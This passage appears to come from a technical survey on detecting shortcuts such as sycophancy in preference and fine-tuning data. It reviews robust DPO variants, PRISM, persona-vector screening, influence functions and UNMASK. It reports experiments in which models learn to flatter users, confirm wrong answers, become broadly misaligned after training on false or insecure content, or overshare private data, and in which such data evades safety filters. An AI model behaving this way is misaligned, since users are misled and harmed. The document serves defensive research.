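Most of the splitting methods also work on preference pairs if the margin replaces the class score. The margin, m, is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

| Method | What it uses in classification | Counterpart for preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Misclassified examples | Pairs with a negative margin |
| EIIL | How the loss changes when all scores grow | −m σ(−m) for each pair |
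| XRM | Labels flipped to match the other twin's prediction | Preferred and rejected responses swapped |
| Clustering | The representation z of an example | z(y⁺) − z(y⁻) |

The DPO margin has two drawbacks. It measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it begins at zero for every pair and doesn't show whether the starting model already flatters users. It also adds up contributions from every token, so longer responses tend to produce larger margins, and some pairs may have the highest losses partly because their responses are long. A separate reward model avoids both problems, and a developer could use a small one to split the data even if the final training uses DPO.

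A pair should stay in the same environment if a developer swaps its two responses and changes the label to match. This swap does not affect the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, but it reverses the sign of the difference between the first and the second. If the developers shuffled the 1,000 pairs and then clustered them by whether the first or the second response agrees with the user, they would get two clusters of about 500, each with 5% conflict pairs. Clustering by whether the preferred response agrees with the user separates the 50 conflict pairs from the other 950.

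A reward model that scores each response separately meets this condition automatically, but one that reads both options in one prompt may not. In the hotel test with reversed correlations, accuracy was 55.7% for the first option and 72.8% for the second, so position seems to have also influenced the choice. For a model that reads both options together, the developer should average the margin over both orders before splitting.

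Splitting pairs by label only reproduces the shuffling, so the parts of earlier methods that rely on classes are no use here. GEORGE and ProME have no meaningful classes to work within, and class balancing, which helped on CivilComments, has no rare class to balance.

### How label noise swamps the conflict pairs

Suppose annotators mislabel a random 20% of the 1,000 pairs, including 190 agreeing pairs and 10 conflict pairs. A reference model that follows agreement now disagrees with the labels on the 190 mislabelled agreeing pairs and the 40 correctly labelled conflict pairs. Conflict pairs make up only 17% of this 230-pair error set.

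JTT would then give extra weight to the whole error set. The table shows the share of the weighted data on which each rule matches the label.

| Weight on the error set | "Prefer agreement" | "Prefer accuracy" | "Prefer disagreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 77% | 80% | 23% |
| 3.3 | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 29% | 86% |

A weight of 20 worked well when all the labels were right, but with noisy labels the intended rule is right on only 29% of the weighted data. A weight between about 3.3 and 4 would remove the advantage of agreement while keeping accuracy the best of the three rules. However, a developer can't know that range without knowing the noise rate.

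Group DRO does not solve this. For a reward model that can judge both accuracy and agreement, ordinary training on the noisy pairs gives accuracy a score of 1.4 and agreement a score of zero, which is what the developers want. Group DRO with the error set as one group keeps accuracy at 1.4 but gives agreement −1.2. The model is then 93% confident in an accurate response that contradicts the user, but only 54% confident in an accurate one that agrees.

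A noise rate of 20% is not extreme. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 73% agreement corresponds to a 16% error rate, and a 20% error rate would give 68% agreement. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, or responses that are about equally good. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this uncertainty comes from subjectivity and from people changing their minds, so collecting more data is unlikely to remove it.

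Repeated labels can help separate the possible causes:

| Check | Random mistake | Difference in taste | Conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask several new annotators | Most reverse the label | The votes stay divided | Most confirm the label |
| Ask the same annotator again | The answer often changes | The answer rarely changes | The answer rarely changes |
| Read many such pairs together | They share no clear property | They share annotators or subjective topics | They share a property, such as a mistaken user |

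The first check is practical because the error set is small. Having three new annotators judge each of the 230 pairs takes 690 labels. Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time and the developer keeps only the pairs whose original label a majority confirms. About 36 of the 40 true conflicts remain, along with 20 of the 190 mislabelled pairs, which raises the share of true conflicts from 17% to 64%. This works only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If most annotators prefer answers that agree with them, they will reject the correct labels on the pairs the developer needs, so it would be better to use people who check the facts.

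In the second check, an annotator who makes random mistakes 20% of the time would give the same answer to a repeated comparison in 68% of cases. An annotator with a consistent taste would nearly always give the same answer.

Kim and colleagues use repeated votes during training instead. In their method, DPO-PRO, q is the estimated probability that people prefer the first response, and ρ sets how far the true probability might lie from it. The method trains on the worst case in that range, which is

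q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model favours the second response, and q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the first,

limited to values between 0 and 1. The effect is to penalise confidence on pairs where the votes are divided. With one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment disappears, and the method becomes ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels artificially.

DPO-PRO also doesn't single out shortcuts. Suppose 80% of votes on each of the 1,000 pairs favour the accurate response, and ρ is 0.1. DPO-PRO would then roughly halve the score for agreement in a reward model that uses only agreement, from 1.21 to 0.59, and the score for accuracy in one that uses only accuracy, from 1.39 to 0.72.

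### Mixtures of annotator types

If annotators differ in taste, a mixture model can try to sort them into types, each with its own reward function. With K types, the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

Σₖ πₖ σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)),

where πₖ is the share of annotators of type k. Fitting the model alternates between estimating each annotator's type and estimating each type's reward function. This requires a record of who labelled what. With one anonymous label per pair, an 80-to-20 mixture of tastes on the conflict pairs looks the same there as a 20% error rate.

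Even with that record, the types of annotator can be hard to tell apart. Suppose some annotators choose by accuracy and others by agreement, and all of them err on 20% of pairs. The first type picks the accurate response 80% of the time and the second type 77%, because the two rules coincide on 95% of pairs. An annotator would need to label about 700 pairs before that difference reached two standard errors. On ten handwritten pairs where the rules conflict, the first type would pick about eight accurate responses and the second about two.

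The mixture also doesn't determine which type the model should follow. Both tastes may be legitimate if half the annotators prefer blunt answers and half prefer gentle ones. But if the split is between correct answers and flattery, the developers presumably want only the reward function that favors correct answers, and the fitted mixture doesn't mark it as the right one.

### Robust training on preference pairs

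Researchers have adapted robust training to preference data, though none of the methods below applies JTT, EIIL or XRM to a reward model or to DPO. These methods differ mainly in what the developer has to supply.

| Approach | What the developer supplies | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Group-robust preference optimization | A group for every pair | The group with the highest loss |
| Distributionally robust reward models and DPO | A limit on how far the data may shift | The pairs with the highest losses |
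| TPO | Groups and three such limits | Groups, reworded prompts and uncertain labels |
| PRISM | A list of suspected shortcuts | Rewards that correlate with them |
| Latent-variable debiasing | A measure of the shortcut, or labels from several identified people | Hidden features linked to the shortcut |

Group-robust preference optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies Group DRO to preference losses. It would suit a developer who had already found the 50 conflict pairs. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) does the same, but also perturbs each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss most, and adds a penalty of ρ times the margin whenever the margin is positive. The penalty caps the best margin on a pair at log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 when ρ = 0.05.

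Their main experiments used pairs of short emotional texts, in which a reward model had chosen the preferred response. They ran four tests, changing the mix of groups, the wording of the prompts, the standard for choosing responses, or all three at once. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over these tests.

| Model | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.2% | 83.7% |
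| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.6% | 86.3% |

The groups seem to have contributed little. Reweighting the groups alone raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% on the smallest Qwen model and left it at 83.4% on the smallest Llama model. Perturbing the prompts alone gave 80.4% on the same Qwen model. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

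Jian and Yang formed six groups by clustering the representations of prompts and responses, and in a second experiment they used the dataset's own categories. Such groups are more likely to reflect topics than shortcuts. If the 50 conflict pairs were spread evenly over six topics, agreement would predict 95% of the labels in each topic, and reweighting the topics wouldn't change that. So the experiments don't show how well group-robust training works when the groups isolate a shortcut.

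Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train without groups, using the worst-case distribution within a total variation distance ρ of the data. Here ρ is the share of the weight that may move. Within each small batch, the method moves that share from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. With ρ = 0.2, that single pair gets more than a fifth of the batch's weight. In the example with 20% noise, an agreement-only reward model gives all 230 pairs in its error set the same high loss, so the pair that gains weight has an 83% chance of being mislabelled.

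They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known better answers.

| ρ | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 45.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 33.5% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 32.3% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

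The best average gain is 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, and accuracy collapses when ρ is large. Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse to requiring robustness to too many possible shifts. Wrong labels could also contribute, since a larger ρ gives them more weight.

DPO tolerated large values of ρ better. Its accuracy on new pairs from the training source rose steadily from 60.9% to 64.5% as ρ went from 0 to 1. On MT-Bench, a different set of comparisons, it peaked at 64.4% with ρ = 0.4, compared with 61.1% for ordinary DPO. The experiments measured general accuracy and did not test how much the models relied on any particular shortcut.

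### Naming the shortcuts in advance

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a list of shortcuts instead of searching for unknown ones. Their method, PRISM, uses a program to measure each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Auditing a dataset for such concepts could provide a list suited to it.

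PRISM minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²,

averaging the first term over the pairs. Φⱼ is the measured value of shortcut j, and K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut values and close to 0 when they differ. The first term therefore asks for a slightly larger margin when the shortcuts can't explain the preference. The second penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the first adjustment changes the required margin by at most 0.1, so the correlation penalty may do more of the work.

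That penalty can also apply to the intended rule. In the 1,000 pairs, accurate responses usually agree, so a reward that depended only on accuracy would have a correlation of 0.9 with agreement. Its penalty would be 81% of the penalty for a reward that depended only on agreement. Listing helpfulness as a shortcut is riskier still, since developers usually want the reward to depend on it.

A PRISM reward model based on Llama-3 8B scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model of the same size and 87.0% for GRM, the next-best model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads reward models, PRISM had the highest average, 71.0%, but it scored 46.9% on the hardest comparisons, where another model based on Llama reached 53.0%. The RM-Bench models had different training data, so these scores don't isolate PRISM's effect.

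Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, while a standard model's rewards correlated strongly with length. This is better evidence that the method does what it was built to do, but it doesn't show how PRISM handles shortcuts missing from the list.

### Recovering the intended features

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate the hidden variables behind a text into spurious and intended ones, then train the reward model only on the intended ones. They prove that the separation is possible in two situations.

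In the first, the developer has a proxy S for the shortcut, such as a record of whether a response contains a certain phrase. The method treats the hidden variables that are independent of S as intended. If S affects the other hidden variables strongly enough, the method can recover the intended ones up to a reversible transformation, which preserves all their information. The independence requirement is demanding. If S recorded agreement in the 1,000 pairs, accuracy would be correlated with S, so the method would treat it as spurious.

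In the second situation, there is no proxy, but several labellers each reward a different subset of the hidden variables. Ng and colleagues show that the variables common to all of them are identifiable if the labellers' rewards are linear and varied enough. Those common variables are the intended ones if every labeller uses all the intended variables and no spurious variable influences every labeller.

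This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem that pooled data can't reveal which features are invariant, because the labellers' identities are side information and the last condition rules out the troublesome case by assumption. If every labeller likes agreement, the method keeps it as an intended feature, just as ZIN would.

Both experiments covered only the first situation. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to responses so that the phrase usually accompanied correct answers in training, then changed that relation in the tests. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all test conditions.

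| Reward model | Added phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| With a penalty for varying with the shortcut | 54% | 34% |
| Trained on the recovered intended variables | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method clearly beats the standard reward model, but 63% and 60% are still low for choices between two responses. All the trained models used BERT representations, and the researchers created both shortcuts themselves. A phrase that a program can detect is much easier to record than agreement expressed in a user's own terms. The version that needs no proxy is closer to a search for unknown shortcuts, but it has a proof and no experimental test.

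## Looking for splits in demonstration data

A preference pair includes a rejected response, so a developer can check whether a reference model ranks the two responses correctly. A demonstration has only a prompt and one good answer. It has no class label, and no wrong alternative for a model to choose by mistake. Supervised fine-tuning lowers a sum of losses over the answer's tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes one at a time:

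−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the answer. The sum includes the choice that matters, such as whether to contradict the user, along with every choice of wording.

### What a high loss means

Suppose a developer turns the 1,000 preference pairs into demonstrations by keeping only the accurate responses. The user is right in 950 of them, and the answer begins with "Yes". The user is mistaken in the other 50, and the answer begins with "No". A reference model that has learned only the shortcut gives "Yes" a probability of 95% whatever the user says. The table shows its loss on four demonstrations, assuming that plain wording has a loss of 0.5 per token and unusual wording has a loss of 0.9.

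| Demonstration | Opening word | Other tokens | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, plain wording, 40 tokens | 0.05 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 0.49 |
| User right, unusual wording, 40 tokens | 0.05 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 0.88 |
| User right, plain wording, 120 tokens | 0.05 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| User mistaken, plain wording, 40 tokens | 3.0 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 0.56 |

Only the last row is a conflict example, and two of the others have a higher total loss. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the unusually worded answer still has the highest average. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses such an average to pick the answer a model is most confident in.

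The conflict shows up in a single token because the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it. After "No", an explanation of the user's mistake is no longer surprising. In real answers the disagreement could begin anywhere, so the developer wouldn't know which token to check.

### Which parts of the earlier methods survive

The adaptations below follow from the form of the loss. None of the experiments later in this section tested them.

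JTT needs a list of mistakes, so the developer has to decide what counts as a mistake. The reference model could answer each prompt, and a judge could compare the substance of its answer with the demonstration. A model that always agrees with the user would fail on the 50 prompts where the user is mistaken, however its answers were worded. This check takes one generated answer and one judgement per demonstration, and it works only if the judge can tell when two answers differ in substance.

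An option that takes less work is to subtract a second model's loss, since unusual wording should raise the loss of both models. If the model before fine-tuning gave "No" a probability of 40%, its loss on that word was 0.9, and fine-tuning raised it by 2.1. On "Yes", fine-tuning lowered the loss by about 0.5. The conflict example then stands out even in the total, if the extra loss from wording cancels. It may not cancel exactly, because fine-tuning on plain answers also raises the loss on unusual ones. The comparison also fails if the starting model already flatters users as much as the reference model does.

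Learning from Failure also compares two models, but uses a ratio of their losses. With the same probabilities, the weight calculated from the opening word alone would be 0.77 for a conflict example and 0.09 for an agreeing one. Calculated over all 40 tokens, the weights would be 0.52 and 0.49, because the loss both models share on the wording is much larger than the difference between their losses.

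EIIL's search measures how an example's loss changes when all the model's scores grow. For a language model, each token contributes

−log p(yₜ) − Hₜ,

where Hₜ is the loss that the model expects on average at that position. This corrects for length, and for places where many different words would fit. It doesn't correct for wording that is odder than the model expects. If the expected loss is 0.5 per token, the unusually worded answer scores about 15 and the conflict example about 3, so the worst split would mainly separate unusual answers from ordinary ones.

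XRM's label flipping has no simple counterpart in demonstration data, because answers don't come from a short list of classes. Each of two models can still score the demonstrations that the other trained on, as in XRM. Clustering is likely to group demonstrations by topic, as it might with preference pairs. Group DRO can train on any groups the developer finds. But groups with long or specialist answers will keep a high loss however well the model learns, so the developer should first subtract a baseline model's loss on each group.

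All these methods look for examples that break a pattern. In demonstrations, the pattern may be a trait that every answer shares, such as eagerness to agree, or a condition that every prompt meets, such as the user being right.

### Planted shortcuts in three kinds of task

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* covers maths and questions about documents, as well as the instruction-following task described earlier. It compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. The test examples covered a wider range than the training examples. The table shows accuracy when 10% and 90% of the training examples contained the planted pattern, averaged over the three sizes of Llama model.

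| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: answers contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document: answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
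| Questions about a document: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: the answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Two further instruction tasks were so hard that average accuracy never rose above 14%.

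Planted words and dates hardly changed accuracy, but the models may still have learned them, because an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be correct. SFT never uses the rejected responses that lack the date, so the model learns to copy the date as part of the style.

The large losses came from patterns that restricted the answers themselves. When 90% of the examples taught "no answer", SFT accuracy fell by 36 points, and the largest model's accuracy fell the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%. The 10% of examples with other answers are conflict examples. A reference model that always replies "no answer" would be easy to detect on these examples because its reply is a fixed phrase. The researchers didn't test whether a splitting method would find them.

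The comparison between training methods is less clear than it looks in the table, because SFT ran for three epochs at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO and KTO ran for one epoch. DPO's losses may be smaller partly because it trained less. The experiment also had no version without the planted pattern, so we can't tell from it how much harm the first 10% did.

### When every demonstration fits both rules

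Africa and Mani's restaurant-review test removes all the conflict examples. They fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to output a review's sentiment as a number. They kept only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, so the training data fit both "judge the sentiment" and "give a high number if the review mentions ambiance."

Excluding runs in which training failed to produce the shortcut, the models followed it an average of 40.3% of the time on 4,279 test reviews where the two rules disagree. They probably didn't follow it on the rest because they could already judge sentiment before fine-tuning. As with the maths questions whose answer was always A, no split of the training data could have reduced the 40.3%.

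The paper is mainly about consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself, for example by using its most confident answers as new demonstrations. These methods had no systematic effect on the restaurant shortcut, reducing reliance on it in half of 173 runs. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reliance fell in nine of ten runs, and the average drop across all ten was 25.5 points, but the researchers ran each combination only once. The new answers came from the models themselves and apparently concerned reviews from the same filtered set, so they added no outside evidence about which rule was right.

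Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used the shortcut from the preference example to create a similar problem. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small language model, to find greatest common divisors. In some demonstrations, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. Afterwards, the model confirmed more wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medical advice. In Africa and Mani's version, about 20 demonstrations were enough to cause the problem. Their models accepted 77.6% of users' wrong answers on average, again excluding failed runs.

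This is the preference dataset without its 50 conflict pairs. Azarbal and colleagues point out that a person could still notice from reading the data that the users are never wrong. The lack of prompts with mistaken users reveals the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the first experiment, which trained GPT-4o on 6,000 completions containing insecure code. This dataset is a particularly hard case for finding hidden splits because "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit all 6,000 completions. An example that could distinguish the two would have to be about something other than code.

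Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced the effect without harmful content. They had a model write wrong solutions to school maths problems, then rewrite them to be more and more wrong. Another model rated each solution from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the solutions into five levels. Typical solutions ranged from mostly correct at the lowest level to nonsense at the highest. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and asked each fine-tuned model unrelated questions about its values and behaviour.

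Misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports had a similar effect. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the starting model had given the training answers less probability than the correct ones. After fine-tuning, the models gave wrong answers but still ranked the true ones higher in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

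On the nonsense solutions, the narrow rule "answer maths problems wrongly" and the broad rule "say things you know to be false" make the same predictions, so splitting the solutions by loss wouldn't separate the two rules. Training harder on the high-loss solutions would probably make matters worse. The split could still be useful for filtering, because it would rank the solutions by how unlikely they are under the starting model.

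*Where is the Mind?* also reports that changing a general character trait lowered the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour, which would explain why models learn the broad rule. If so, the easier rule is the unwanted one, as most splitting methods assume, but it fits every training example, so there are no mistakes to expose it.

Correct demonstrations can also lead to misgeneralization. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asked permission before using information from emails or files, and in the other it used whatever was relevant without asking. Every use of information was appropriate for a personal assistant. Models trained on the second kind of response lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy on a test of when to share private details, while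 models trained on the first kind lost less than 1.5%. The second kind included no case where sharing would have been wrong, so the data fitted both "use your user's files to help your user" and "share whatever helps".

### Screening by trait

If a dataset has no conflict examples, a developer can still look for examples likely to push the model towards an unwanted trait. The table compares several ways to do this. None has clearly found a harmful subset that nobody had already named, although two come close.

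| Approach | What the developer must know in advance | When it works | Has it found an unnamed subset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on trait directions | The trait | Before training | No |
| Influence estimates | The unwanted behaviour | After training | Partly: the most harmful examples within a planted set |
| Tracing the loss of a known ability | The ability that the model lost | After training | Partly: emotional and introspective exchanges |
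| Activation differences | Nothing about the behaviour | After training | No: it reveals the subject of the data, not individual examples |
| Feature strength | Both competing features | Before the main training run | No |

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. Researchers find it by prompting the model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and comparing the activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give two ways to score a demonstration with prompt x and answer y against a persona vector v:

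- **Vector filter:** v · a(x, y)
- **Projection difference:** v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here, a is the activation and y′ is the answer the model would give anyway. The second score takes longer to calculate because the model has to generate y′, but it discounts examples that resemble the model's current behaviour, from which it has little left to learn.

Kowal and colleagues tested both scores on datasets in which half the examples were ordinary and half were bad, such as false medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. The scores worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on maths mistakes, which don't look evil.

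The researchers also tested the vector filter on real data, the OpenAssistant conversations, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The filter worked in practice, but the researchers chose the trait in advance, and the filter didn't reveal any new kind of harmful conversation.

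Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a pair of datasets that this kind of screening can't tell apart. They taught models 12 false facts in two ways. To write the first dataset, they instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they instead described a world in which the fact was true. They then fine-tuned models on only the questions and answers, without these prompts. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

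Eight persona vectors, including evil and dishonesty, detected that both versions were false but scored them similarly. Conventional filters did worse. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, although it and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful advice. The starting model's disbelief in the fact wouldn't distinguish the two versions either, because both assert it.

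Scores from different subjects are also hard to compare. Within each subject, data that was more wrong scored higher for dishonesty. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues pooled 20 datasets from four subjects, the dishonesty score's correlation with misalignment was only 0.05, while the machiavellianism score's was 0.78. A developer who had tracked only dishonesty would have had almost no warning of misalignment across subjects.

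Whether training uses a persona direction can depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, used the misalignment direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A score calculated from only the starting model and the data would be the same for both methods.

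### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal and colleagues write the influence of example z on a behaviour φ as

I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Moving the model's weights along ∇ℓ(z) raises the loss on z, and moving them along ∇φ strengthens the behaviour. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. An example has a large positive influence if learning it also strengthens the behaviour.

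The developer needs a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of one bad answer. Incidental wording in that answer can skew the influence estimate. For a violent answer that also mentioned privacy and the law, the examples ranked most influential concerned topics such as legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues' alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the single answer with the model's activation along a trait direction. It removed misaligned data more effectively than ordinary influence functions in all their tests with planted examples, but it again requires the developer to name the trait.

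Computation time is another obstacle. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference, and nearly 20 minutes with either influence method. The last figure doesn't include calculating H⁻¹, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

These tests uncovered some structure that nobody had labelled. On the insecure-code dataset, training on all the examples gave an evil score near 1%, while training on only the most influential ones gave a score about ten times higher. The researchers knew which half of the data contained insecure code, but not which examples would do the most harm. They grouped such examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features, to describe what the examples share.

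Ranking demonstrations by how much they contribute to a behavior is less useful when they all contribute equally. If a developer traced a model's habit of confirming wrong divisors back to Azarbal and colleagues' data, the list would probably contain every demonstration in which a user proposes an answer. Deleting them would remove the problem, but it would also remove any chance to teach the model how to check a user's work.

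Goel and colleagues came closer to finding an unnamed property. They started from the model's loss of privacy judgement and looked for the training examples that pushed the model away from its privacy-preserving representations. These tended to be introspective or emotionally engaged exchanges, which contain no privacy violations for a filter to catch. But the researchers already knew privacy was the problem and had chosen one of their datasets for its emotional conversations, so the finding narrowed down a suspicion more than it revealed an unexpected subset.

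*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a method that doesn't require guessing the behaviour in advance. It runs a model from before and after fine-tuning on unrelated web text, averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translates the result into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "high". An AI agent with this information and access to both models correctly concluded that the fine-tuned model recommended risk-taking even outside finance. Across 33 specially trained models, such agents identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

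The method doesn't use the training data, so it can't identify individual examples. A developer could use its description to choose a trait, then score each training example for that trait. But the signal mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so it may be weak for the broad datasets used to train assistants.

### Predicting which feature will win

Feature strength, a measure that came out of experiments with language-model classifiers in 2026, predicts what a model will learn when two features always occur together. Researchers train a classifier on such data, for example Spanish code against English prose, then test it on English code and Spanish prose. The average log-odds on these test cases show whether it follows language or content. After many such contests, a least-squares fit gives each feature A a strength s_A, so that

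average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B.

If agreement had a strength of 6 and accuracy 2, the difference of 4 would mean odds of about 55 to 1 that the model favours agreement when the two conflict. In those experiments, the fitted strengths predicted the winner in about 92% of held-out fine-tuning contests. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn something else.

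This measure needs no conflict examples in the fine-tuning data, so a developer could use it on data like the restaurant reviews. But the developer has to name both features and write test cases that separate them, and the ranking comes mainly from classifiers that choose between two labels. The strengths also don't show which demonstrations contain the stronger feature, or whether an unlisted third feature is stronger than both.

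## Describing a split in words and testing whether the model relies on it

A splitting method returns a list of examples, and what the developer should do with them depends on what they have in common. Suppose a method picks out 50 of the 1,000 preference pairs. If the user is mistaken in all of them, the developer should give them more weight. If annotators mislabelled them, the developer should correct or drop them. If they are dangerous requests where the preferred response is a refusal, the model should learn both to help users in general and to refuse these requests, so it would be a mistake to train it out of helping.

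Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data is not enough to identify which of two rules is the shortcut. Someone therefore has to make this judgement, and they need a description of the group in words to do it.

Once a split has been described, a developer can also test whether the model relies on it. A feature can predict the training labels without the model using it. The direct test is to change only that feature, producing what researchers call a counterfactual, and see whether the model's output changes. In the preference example, a developer could edit the prompt so that the user holds the opposite opinion, and leave both responses unchanged. The accurate response is still accurate, so a reward model that judges only accuracy would give the same scores. Under the agreement-only model, the accurate response would go from scoring 2.9 higher than the other response to scoring 2.9 lower.

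### Rules that a program can run

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the description and the test for text classifiers. Their method starts from a language model's guesses about the data, not from a classifier's mistakes:

1. **Propose rules.** GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a description and a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any example.
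2. **Clean up the rules.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each expression matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. A program then merges near-duplicates.
3. **Filter by statistics.** Test whether each rule is associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false. Repeat the test on held-out data, and keep the ten best rules that pass both times.
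4. **Edit examples.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The Python expression shows whether the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the intended answer.
5. **Measure reliance.** Compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average drop is more than three points and is significant at the 1% level.
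6. **Form groups.** Run the confirmed rules on the whole training set. Each combination of a label with the presence or absence of a pattern is a group for retraining.

On MultiNLI, where a model decides how two sentences are related, 625 suggestions were narrowed to 172 distinct rules and then to ten. One run cost about $10 in language model fees. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the ten rules on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The table shows some of the rules, with the average drop for BERT.

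| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Drop after removal | Models relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Second sentence follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT |
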